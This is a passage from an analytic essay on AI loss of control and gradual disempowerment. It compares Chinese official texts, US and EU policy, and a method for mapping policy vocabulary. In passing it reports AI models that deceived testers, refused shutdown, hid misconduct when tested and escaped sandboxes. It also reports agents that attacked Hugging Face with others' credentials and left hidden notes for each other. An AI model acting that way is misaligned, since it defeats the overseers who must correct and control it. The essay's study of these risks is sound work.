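### Alexandr Wang and the "handover"

Company leaders have also raised the worry about a peaceful loss of power. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote on X that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He called it "lazy" for people in his industry to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left to solve. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wants technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment".

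He also expressed the more familiar fear, saying it was hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He wrote the post after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's chatbot Claude. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified.

The next day, he added that leaders of other AI companies had already said much of this, but that the path was not inevitable, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He praised Meta for delaying its Muse model. He also praised its head, Mark Zuckerberg, for asking AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself.

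That proposal might slow an intelligence explosion, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment. AI would take over people's work by serving customers, since those customers include companies that want fewer employees and ministries that want faster decisions.

The post shows that a senior executive sees human agency as a separate issue from safety, but it is weak evidence that his company will act on that view. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian complained that Alexandr Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the post's premise, arguing that the danger comes from "technofascists" and not from software. Her worry is closer to that of Davidson and his co-authors, although she doesn't expect superintelligence.

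### A ministry over ten years

A hypothetical ministry in a democracy receives 600,000 applications for disability benefits a year, and its 4,000 caseworkers each decide 150 of them. Over ten years, the ministry hands the work to AI systems, all of which do what it asks.

| Year | What the ministry does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI summarises each file, and a caseworker decides | Very little |
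| 3 | AI recommends a decision, and caseworkers nearly always agree | The habit of judging each case afresh |
| 5 | AI decides the routine cases, and 3,200 caseworkers leave | Most of the people who might refuse an unfair order or warn a journalist |
| 7 | AI drafts the benefit rules, which grow to 6,000 pages, and handles most appeals | Rules that an applicant or a member of parliament can follow |
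| 10 | Forty officials oversee the system, and the training college closes | The ability to do the work without AI |

Each step makes sense at the time because applicants wait days instead of months, mistakes become rarer and taxpayers save money. But in year ten, the 40 officials would have about seven minutes per case if they checked every one and did nothing else.

Then a new minister wants to cut spending by 5 per cent and asks the system for options. She picks one that requires an extra medical form. The requirement is legal and sounds reasonable, but many applicants are too ill to get the form and give up. In year one, caseworkers would have met these people, and some would have bent the rules for them while others complained to their union or the newspapers. In year ten, officials see only that spending has fallen as planned.

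The minister is still in charge, and voters can still remove her. But if her successor wanted human caseworkers back, he would have to hire and train thousands of them while 600,000 applications arrived every year. He would probably ask the system to plan the change and rely on its estimate of the cost.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* focuses on whether people could realistically get their influence back. Delegating decisions is usually harmless if people can change the rules or take the decisions back. The ministry has made taking them back very difficult, but a determined government could probably still do it with help from other departments. It would be much harder if the tax office, the courts and the police had all done the same.

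Engineers might say no one has lost control, since the system would stop if the minister told it to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses "loss of control" more broadly and notes that this broader sense is similar to the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who uses "disenfranchisement" for a form of disempowerment in which AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. The ministry is a small example, since its AI plays a large part in determining the options ministers can choose from.

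The ministry could have kept the ability to return to human decision-making by having 400 caseworkers decide a random tenth of the applications without AI. That would preserve their skills and show where human and machine decisions differed. It would also cost a tenth of the original payroll, and a finance minister might see only 400 salaries paid for slower decisions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such safeguards cost, the more reason people have to bypass them.

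### What Western and Chinese writers would object to

Kulveit and colleagues would worry most about year five, when the ministry no longer needs most of its staff and can more easily stop caring about the public. Davidson and his co-authors would ask who can give the system orders and whether anyone could secretly change those orders.

Many Chinese writers on *zhutixing* (subjectivity) would object by year three, when the caseworkers stop judging for themselves. A Marxist might compare the caseworkers to weavers reduced to tending mechanical looms. These writers could object even if every applicant received the right amount, because they value human judgment in itself.

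The Western argument depends more on results. Kulveit and colleagues define a well-aligned institution as one that gives people what they want, so their case would be weaker if the automated ministry kept everyone satisfied. But they also write that people who could no longer direct the economy towards their own goals would have suffered an enormous loss, even if they lived comfortably.

Other Western writers are closer to the Chinese concern about losing human judgment. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) argues that algorithms are eroding human judgment and replacing it with correlation and prediction. It uses the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's term "algorithmic governmentality" for a way of running society in which human decisions follow predictive models. Chinese authors have more established terms for discussing this concern.

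The clearest disagreement is about the state. Yuan Wei hopes that automation under socialism will give workers free time. The Western argument is that these workers would depend completely on the state for their living, while the state would no longer need their work, their taxes or, if robots do the fighting, their military service. It would make little difference whether the state called itself socialist. The Party says it rules for the people, but Kulveit and colleagues ask what would make any government keep such a promise once it could safely break it.

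Davidson and his co-authors would apply the same test to an American president as to the general secretary of the Communist Party, something Chinese scholars can't easily do in print.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They want governments to tax AI revenues, require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI may own, which would give new powers to institutions they distrust. They describe limits on AI's influence as stopgaps.

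## Loss of control in Chinese official documents

Chinese official documents have described AI escaping human control since 2024, though people who don't read Chinese sometimes assume, as logogram complains, that nobody in China discusses the risks of AI. In November 2026 the Communist Party's journal of theory warned that AI could threaten human survival. But describing a danger is easier than making companies guard against it, so it also matters who issued each text and whether anyone has to obey it.

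### Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The standards committee TC260 has issued an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It wrote the first edition in order to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The CAC guides this work, so the framework shows what the regulator is willing to endorse.

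| Edition | Loss of control | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might gain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control | Risks in AI itself and in how people use it |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | Knock-on risks to jobs and ethics, and principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have already deceived testers and refused orders to shut down | Separate treatment of agents and robots, and five grades of risk |

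In 2024 TC260 wrote only that it could not rule out (不排除) a struggle for control. That commits it to very little, since a committee can decline to rule out something it considers extremely unlikely. But standards committees don't normally list dangers they think absurd, and this document was meant for practical use. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to the private sector.

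An AI agent can copy itself or collect passwords without being aware of anything, so including self-awareness in the scenario makes it look more remote than it needs to. An official who agrees with one essayist in the *Hongqi Wengao* forum that AI has no consciousness could conclude that AI will never compete with people.

The "leap" in the 2025 edition brings the scenario closer to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. It also makes preparation more urgent, because engineers may not get a series of small failures to learn from. TC260 added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and experts writing on the CAC's website explained it in stronger terms than the framework itself. According to CNA, one wrote that the principle guards against risks to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose". China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai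 AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In his account, the framework protects national security and social stability as well as the long-term survival of humanity, with no need to choose between them.

TC260 released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the framework's guiding principle as 强化风险意识、确保安全可控, "strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable". Xi had used those words in a speech two months earlier, so TC260 was presenting its technical work as carrying out his instructions.

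According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the new edition includes expert analysis of models that cheated in tests and refused to shut down. In two years, TC260 had moved from describing a future it could not rule out to behaviour that researchers had already seen. Such behaviour usually appears in tests designed to provoke it, so these cases show that it is possible but not how common it is.

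All three editions also deal with weapons. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI could help people without expert training to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to OhmyNews, the third edition covers every catastrophic risk that American politicians discuss and many that they don't. These include threats to official ideology, cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and the strain that AI puts on China's climate targets. TC260 also counts supply chains cut by foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI.

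OhmyNews draws too neat a contrast when it concludes that Americans fear technology escaping from people, while China fears technology escaping from the order of state and society. The Chinese document covers models that refuse to shut down, which would be escaping from people. OhmyNews is also comparing proposals before the US Congress with a technical document, and a technical committee has more room for a long list than a politician does. The length of TC260's list makes it hard to tell how much weight the committee gives to loss of control, and a company with a small safety team could spend the whole year on the other items.

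The September report on frontier AI that Samm Sacks cited has links to the CAC and covers loss of control of a superintelligence. It is good evidence that people around the regulator think about more than censorship, but it does not oblige companies to do anything.

On 15 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering questions about American researchers' warnings, called for countries to strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He mentioned the new framework in the same statement, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). Mentioning it allowed him to show that China was already acting.

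### Managing agents like employees

The most practical part of the third edition is an appendix on AI agents. It recommends that a company give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person approve high-risk operations. When the company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any of the agent's processes that are still running. OhmyNews compares these steps to hiring, authorising and dismissing staff.

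Suppose a shipping company in Ningbo uses an AI agent to book cargo space. The agent has an identification number, can spend up to 50,000 yuan and has no access to the payroll. If it tries to charter a whole ship, the system requires a manager's approval. If it starts sending strange requests at night, engineers can see which agent is responsible and cancel its access. These controls would prevent many ordinary accidents and make the rest easier to investigate.

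These measures are weaker against an agent that looks for ways around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never asked anyone to approve the attack, and used other people's login details. Clearing leftover processes would also have missed the notes that agents left for each other in a shared store. The appendix's measures therefore need the support of strong technical barriers as well as a good system of permissions.

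OhmyNews argues that China has redefined agents as actors working inside an organisation instead of tools. If so, TC260 has contradicted the many Chinese writers who insist that AI is only a tool. But numbering agents and restricting who uses them does not make them actors, since a warehouse can do the same with its forklifts. The requirement for human approval comes closer to supporting the claim, because only a machine that makes decisions needs to have them approved. Even so, TC260 can regulate those decisions without settling whether an agent is a subject in the philosophical sense.

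The May 2026 policy on agents had already told developers to get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside them, CNA reported. Hugging Face had suffered almost exactly this kind of attack in July.

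### Zeng Yi in the *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The conversation, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), is one of the most direct discussions of the subject in a Party newspaper. Zeng's views later appeared in English in *China Daily*.

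Peng began with the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. He described it as a call to 暂缓 (*zanhuan*), or postpone, such work, which is milder than the prohibition its signatories wanted. He then asked why superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions, which people had learned to use safely.

Zeng replied that no earlier tool is a good comparison, because a superintelligence might think for itself and outdo people in every respect. He named failed alignment and loss of control as the "core" risks. If a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, its great ability could turn the difference into a catastrophe. It would also learn from online data full of bad human behaviour. Zeng pointed out that today's language models have deceived people to avoid replacement, and have hidden misconduct when they detected that they were being tested.

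Much of this could have come from a Western safety researcher. Zeng also doubts that the usual method of training models, in which people reward the answers they prefer, will work on a superintelligence. He hopes such a system could develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. He does not explain how engineers would produce these qualities, or how they would tell real empathy from imitation when a model that hides misconduct during tests could also fake kindness.

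He wants safety to be part of the model, like a gene that nobody can delete. This conflicts with the common and growing practice among Chinese companies of publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Experts quoted by CNA warn that people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. Even if a company builds safety in carefully, it cannot control what happens to a copy on someone else's computer.

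Zeng ends by saying that it is better to slow down slightly and lay a firm foundation for safety than to rush humanity into a danger from which it could never recover. Such a danger closely matches the usual definition of existential risk. The conversation shows that a Chinese scientist could recommend slowing down in the Party's main newspaper, in response to questions from one of the paper's own commentators. It appeared as commentary on page 7, so it did not commit the government to following that advice.

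### Xi's question about thinking machines

Xi gave the keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He spoke two days before OpenAI's own security alert about the Hugging Face attack, so he was not reacting to it. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a comment on the *Qiushi* website, lists the four questions Xi asked:

- When machines begin to think, how should people get along with them?
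- When algorithms take part in decisions, what will guarantee safety?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the gap between rich and poor countries keeps growing, how can everyone benefit?

The original wording of the last question mentions only a growing "gap" (鸿沟), but Chinese officials generally use the word for the difference between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

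In his speech, Xi made four points, on open innovation, safety, exchange between civilisations and global governance. Under safety, he asked for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is "safe and controllable". After describing the speech, Zhong and a later article in *Qiushi* both include nearly the same passage. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control, and it opposes countries that put their own security above that of others. Because the wording is so similar, both writers probably took it from the speech.

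Xi had already called for human control in 2023. His question about thinking machines was more unusual because it suggests that people may eventually have to get along with AI. A month earlier, an essayist in *Hongqi Wengao* had warned against treating AI as a kind of subject. Xi's question doesn't contradict that warning outright, since people also talk loosely of a chess computer "thinking", but by asking it he gave scholars permission to discuss the topic.

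In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026), the Party journal *Qunzhong* asked several contributors about the development of AI. Tang Shiqi, who heads the School of International Studies at Peking University, wrote that AI's logic already surpasses that of the strongest human brain. He thought people would never choose to be ruled by AI, but wondered whether they could avoid handing over their place as masters of the world.

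Tang puts his hopes in intuition, morality and feeling, which AI now lacks, although he leaves open whether it will always lack them. Because AI learns from people, who still deceive, rob and kill each other, he expects relations with AI to be dangerous until people treat one another more humanely. This may be true, but it does little to help regulators make immediate decisions about new models.

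### *Qiushi* on the Hugging Face attack

Zhong Yan's comment appeared on 24 July, a few days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack. The title uses a slang term for blame, "pot" (锅), to ask who will carry it for a possible loss of control. Zhong opens by saying that something humanity has long feared has finally happened. He compares the agents to students who climb out of an examination room and search the teacher's desk for the answers.

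Zhong then explains Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and gives the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also includes Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines, but reports that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, not science fiction. Officials who read the *Qiushi* website could therefore find the main Western argument there, attributed to Bostrom.

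One of the comment's best points is that safe answers don't guarantee safe actions, because a capable agent can combine hundreds of harmless-looking steps into a course of action its designers never imagined. This is a problem for China's own filing system, which judges a chatbot by its answers, since an agent could pass every question and still break into a hospital's computer systems.

Zhong blames the attack partly on American policy, arguing that it leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. OpenAI's poor supervision gives this view some support. But in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CNA. Poor supervision may make such escapes more likely, but Chinese models are capable of them too.

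The comment ends by rejecting any suggestion that people should refuse to develop or use AI. It calls on leading companies to build AI cautiously and on governments to regulate it faster. Zhong accepts much of the Western diagnosis, including the most frightening part, but does not accept that frontier AI development has to slow down.

### The warning of November 2026

The strongest statement about loss of control appeared in the printed edition of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an article on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, describes deepfakes of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that could start a war by mistake. It then begins a sentence with "even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是).

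The sentence makes three claims: frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束); during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect; and AI might even create a major risk "threatening human survival" (威胁人类生存).

Of the three claims, only the one about existing models is a statement of fact. The other two are about what might happen, and Qing gives no probability. Still, the sentence contains much of the Western argument, including rapid improvement, misaligned goals and possible extinction. It leaves out why a machine with different goals would seek power and why people could not stop it.

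The translation of 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) is uncertain. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could simply mean that AI is advancing quickly. The rest of the article favours the stronger meaning, "intelligence explosion", because Qing also writes that advanced agents show signs of continually evolving by themselves.

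Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers the extinction warning in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. Others may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, especially since the article does not ask anyone to slow down. These readings can both be right, because the editors would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership considered the idea ridiculous, but printing it does not require any ministry to act.

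The article's proposals support the cautious reading. Qing wants governments to share tools that detect dangers, leave industry room to experiment and set safety "red lines", but does not say where to draw them. Because rival countries distrust each other, Qing suggests they start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This list does not include the danger that Qing finds most alarming. Starting with easy subjects is a sensible way to build trust, but it assumes that there is enough time.

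The warning also helps China's diplomacy. If no country can handle such a danger alone, there is a stronger case for the United Nations and for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped to set up in Shanghai in 2026. This doesn't make the warning insincere. logogram argues that Chinese scientists' warnings would be a very inefficient way of deceiving foreigners, since they mostly appear in Chinese, for Chinese audiences. The *Qiushi* article was also written in Chinese, for a journal that officials read.

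Some Chinese companies are working towards the process it describes. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Neither company can know whether it is approaching a red line until someone says where the red lines are.

### What Chinese scientists fear

Scientists helped bring these ideas into official documents, and some had held them for years. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could improve itself and surpass people. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that nobody knew whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues traced the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability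 of consciousness".

In 2023 Huang signed an open letter that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He later preferred to speed up defence, saying that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. logogram observes that Huang's own academy has produced little research on safety. Better defences may stop a hacker who uses AI, but it is harder to build them against an AI that is more intelligent than the people building them.

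Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became as clever as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that engineers could not reliably predict or correct neural networks. logogram notes that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress such problems.

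Zhang also thinks that a machine that becomes more intelligent needs some freedom and initiative, so people cannot make it obey completely. If he is right, high capability and constant human control may be incompatible, though Chinese officials demand both. Xi's formula does not specify which should take priority.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to advance at the same rate as capability. On a graph of safety against capability, progress should follow a 45-degree line, so he calls this the "AI-45° Law". The law is a rule that developers ought to follow, and it depends on measuring safety and capability on comparable scales, though they are very different things. If a model's mathematics score rises by 20 points, nobody knows how much more reliably the model must shut down for safety to keep pace.

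In 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI offered a more usable rule, a framework for managing frontier risks with "yellow lines" and "red lines". If a model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, its developer should add safeguards and restrict who can use it. If it crosses a red line, which marks an unacceptable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment. A model below both lines can go into ordinary use while its developer keeps monitoring it.

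For example, a laboratory might test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The yellow line could be copying itself with help from the testers, and the red line could be doing so in a realistic setting against active defences. People could dispute the numbers and conditions, but everyone would know before the test which result meant "stop". Qing's undefined red lines don't provide that. However, the framework is voluntary, and the company that wants to release the model may also run the test.

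In the laboratory's first tests, published in July 2025, no leading model crossed a red line, although most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. Those models were much weaker than the agents of 2026, so the results provide little evidence about today's danger.

Some Chinese scientists have also signed joint warnings with Western colleagues. In April 2026 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London. They warned in a joint statement that groups with limited technical ability could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). The warning concerns people misusing AI, which governments may find easier to discuss than machines with goals of their own.

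logogram adds some reasons for caution about all such statements. Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party, some may repeat a message that officials gave them, and others may want to look farsighted to foreign colleagues. But where the leadership has not settled its view, experts have considerable freedom, and Huang was writing about superintelligence long before it was fashionable.

### What anyone has to obey

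China's standards body, foreign ministry and Party journals have all described loss of control of AI, and some of these texts mention human survival, so the claim that China does not recognise extreme AI risk is wrong. There is more support for the narrower criticism that China has few binding rules specifically for this danger.

| Text | Status | What it requires of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's July 2026 speech | Direction from the top leader | Nothing directly, but officials must work out how to follow it |
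| Framework 1.0 to 3.0 | Guidance from a standards committee | Nothing by itself, though later standards can make parts of it compulsory |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Better ways to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| Standard on the identity of agents, 2026 | Technical guidance | Nothing by itself |
| Standard on the safety of agents | Mandatory, but still a draft | Compliance once it takes effect |
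| Shanghai AI Laboratory's lines | Voluntary | Nothing |
| *People's Daily* and *Qiushi* texts | Commentary | Nothing |

Guidance can strongly influence what companies do in China. According to OhmyNews, a framework shapes national standards, which shape the industry rules that companies apply. A company that needs the CAC's permission to launch its next chatbot also has reason to follow advice it could legally ignore. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, according to CNA. But guidance can also loosen the rules. The third edition proposes trial schemes that can free companies from liability if they meet certain conditions.

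Emergency planning raises the same difficulty. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety among the matters officials should prepare for, and the *Qiushi* texts call for early warning and emergency response. A useful plan would have to be much more specific. If engineers in Guizhou noticed at night that an unknown AI agent was copying itself between data centres, they would need to know whom to call, and someone would need the authority to disconnect a centre that also serves hospitals.

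The agent might already have reached another country. Qing describes flaws in open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and says that differing reporting rules delayed the response. Qing names neither the models nor the companies, so the example is hard to check. But the problem is real, because a Chinese official could follow the national plan perfectly and still have no agreed way to warn the owner of a server abroad.

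A company in Hangzhou might find in a private test that its new model evades shutdown. The framework would advise the company to take the problem seriously, and the policy on agents would tell it to improve its controls. But because the filing rules cover only public services, the company could probably continue training the model without breaking any rule written for this danger.

The mandatory standard on agents could change that. Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects it to be the first of its kind in the world, CNA reported. If the standard requires companies to show that an agent stops when told to, even when stopping means failing its task, it will turn part of the official language about control into a test that products can pass or fail. But if it requires only identity numbers, activity logs and a written safety plan, a company could comply fully even if its agent ignores orders to stop.

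## What governments and media in the United States, Europe and China emphasise

China lacks binding rules on loss of control, but Western governments also have few. The United States has almost none at the federal level, and its president talks mainly about beating China. The European Union has binding rules that cover loss of control, but much more of its law is about health and fundamental rights. In the West, fear of extinction is found mostly among researchers, some company heads and a few legislators.

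### The American government

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and makes 103 recommendations for winning it, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Common Dreams (2026) reports that an executive order in November 2025 compared the task to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

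The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the US AI Action Plan, according to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe. Vice President JD Vance had earlier told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. The government then renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The White House's AI Action Plan includes some of the work that safety researchers want, under other names. IAPS, an American think tank, welcomed its programme at DARPA, the military research agency, on interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its answers), control and robustness. The lawyer Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, quotes the plan as saying that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The plan therefore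 treats extreme danger mainly as a national security issue.

The government has acted on that view. CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain, a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability. All three models are Chinese, so Washington also learns from the tests how strong its rival is. In March 2026 Anthropic's leaders told the White House that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people the Wilson Center cites. In June the government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the system after Anthropic's partners found ways around its safeguards. That restriction makes sense if the danger is a weapon in the wrong hands, but it would do nothing about a model that escaped from an American company.

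Progress against biological weapons is harder to see. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide system for enforcing checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which the plan had called for, though some of the work may be secret.

Trump has wavered over how much AI oversight to allow. On 2 June he signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the June order and a security memorandum issued days later as signs that the government was becoming more cautious.

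In September, Trump refused when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told a reporter on 13 September, according to a Common Dreams opinion piece very critical of him. He said that people who wanted guardrails were bringing up things that would never happen. The next day he wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

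Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check this monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The monitoring would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in ways nobody intended.

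The last item describes what happened at Hugging Face, so the accord does address loss of control on a small scale. But it is voluntary and has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they must apply. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor who gives it a good report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

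An American company can release a frontier model without government permission, while a Chinese company needs a filing number to offer a chatbot to the public. The Chinese check is stricter, but it mostly concerns what the chatbot says. Neither government requires a developer to prove that a model will shut down when ordered to.

### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to address existential risk through law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company that broke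 it, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors' press release as reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, quotes Sanders calling AI "an existential threat to humanity". It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". The last phrase is close to the Chinese idea of political security, although American voters can remove their government. Casar named two sources of danger, rogue AI and "the wrong humans".

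MeriTalk's summary of the bill gives a broader definition, close to that of AGI, covering AI that merely *matches* people across a wide range of tasks. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might qualify as AGI, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Under the broader definition, the ban might therefore cover a product already on sale.

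The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Less drastic proposals have wider support. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties, mentioning agents that had escaped, asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. These efforts show that the fear of losing control of AI has reached American politics, though they are not government policy.

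### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act sorts many uses of AI by how much harm they could do. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has extra duties because a hidden bias could violate applicants' fundamental rights. The company must show that the software meets the law's requirements before selling it, much as a maker of medical devices must.

The Act adds separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and an introductory passage mentions models that copy themselves. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply. Companies that sign it agree to examine four risks in particular: chemical,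 biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

European law thus goes further than American or Chinese law in giving developers duties that cover loss of control, though extinction is not its main subject. In the European texts that Guo and Zhang studied, "high risk", the legal category for products like the hiring software, appears 440 times, "fundamental rights" 135 times and "systemic risk" 132 times.

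Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies extreme dangers, including whether a model can copy itself to other computers. The government kept extreme risks in the institute's work when it renamed the institute, but said that it would not focus on bias or free speech. The institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests.

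### How Guo and Zhang mapped official texts

Guo and Zhang argue that the three governments mean different things by "safety". They used official texts including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but do not say how many came from each side.

They first joined expressions such as "high risk" into single terms, using a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A program then moved a window of fifteen words along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. To find out whether two terms, *x* and *y*, met more often than chance would predict, they calculated

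NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ P(*x*, *y*)

P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. If "stability" is in 10 windows out of 1,000 and *anquan* is in 100, they would be expected to share one window by chance. If they share 8, they appear together eight times as often as expected, and the formula gives 0.43. Guo and Zhang linked terms that passed this test. They also kept links for a few essential terms, such as "AI" and "safety", that appeared with other terms often enough, because the formula tends to give common words low scores.

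The result is a network of 50 terms for each government. Guo and Zhang measured a term's importance in two main ways. *Degree centrality* is the share of the other 49 terms it is linked to. *Eigenvector centrality* also gives more weight to links with terms that themselves score high.

For example, suppose a network contains only "content", "label" and "safety". "Content" has links to both of the others, which have no link to each other. Each term's score must be the total of its neighbours' scores divided by the same number, which in this network is about 1.4. If "label" and "safety" each score 1, "content" scores 1.4:

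- The neighbours of "content" total 2, and 2 ÷ 1.4 is about 1.4.
- The only neighbour of "label" scores 1.4, and 1.4 ÷ 1.4 is 1. The same is true of "safety".

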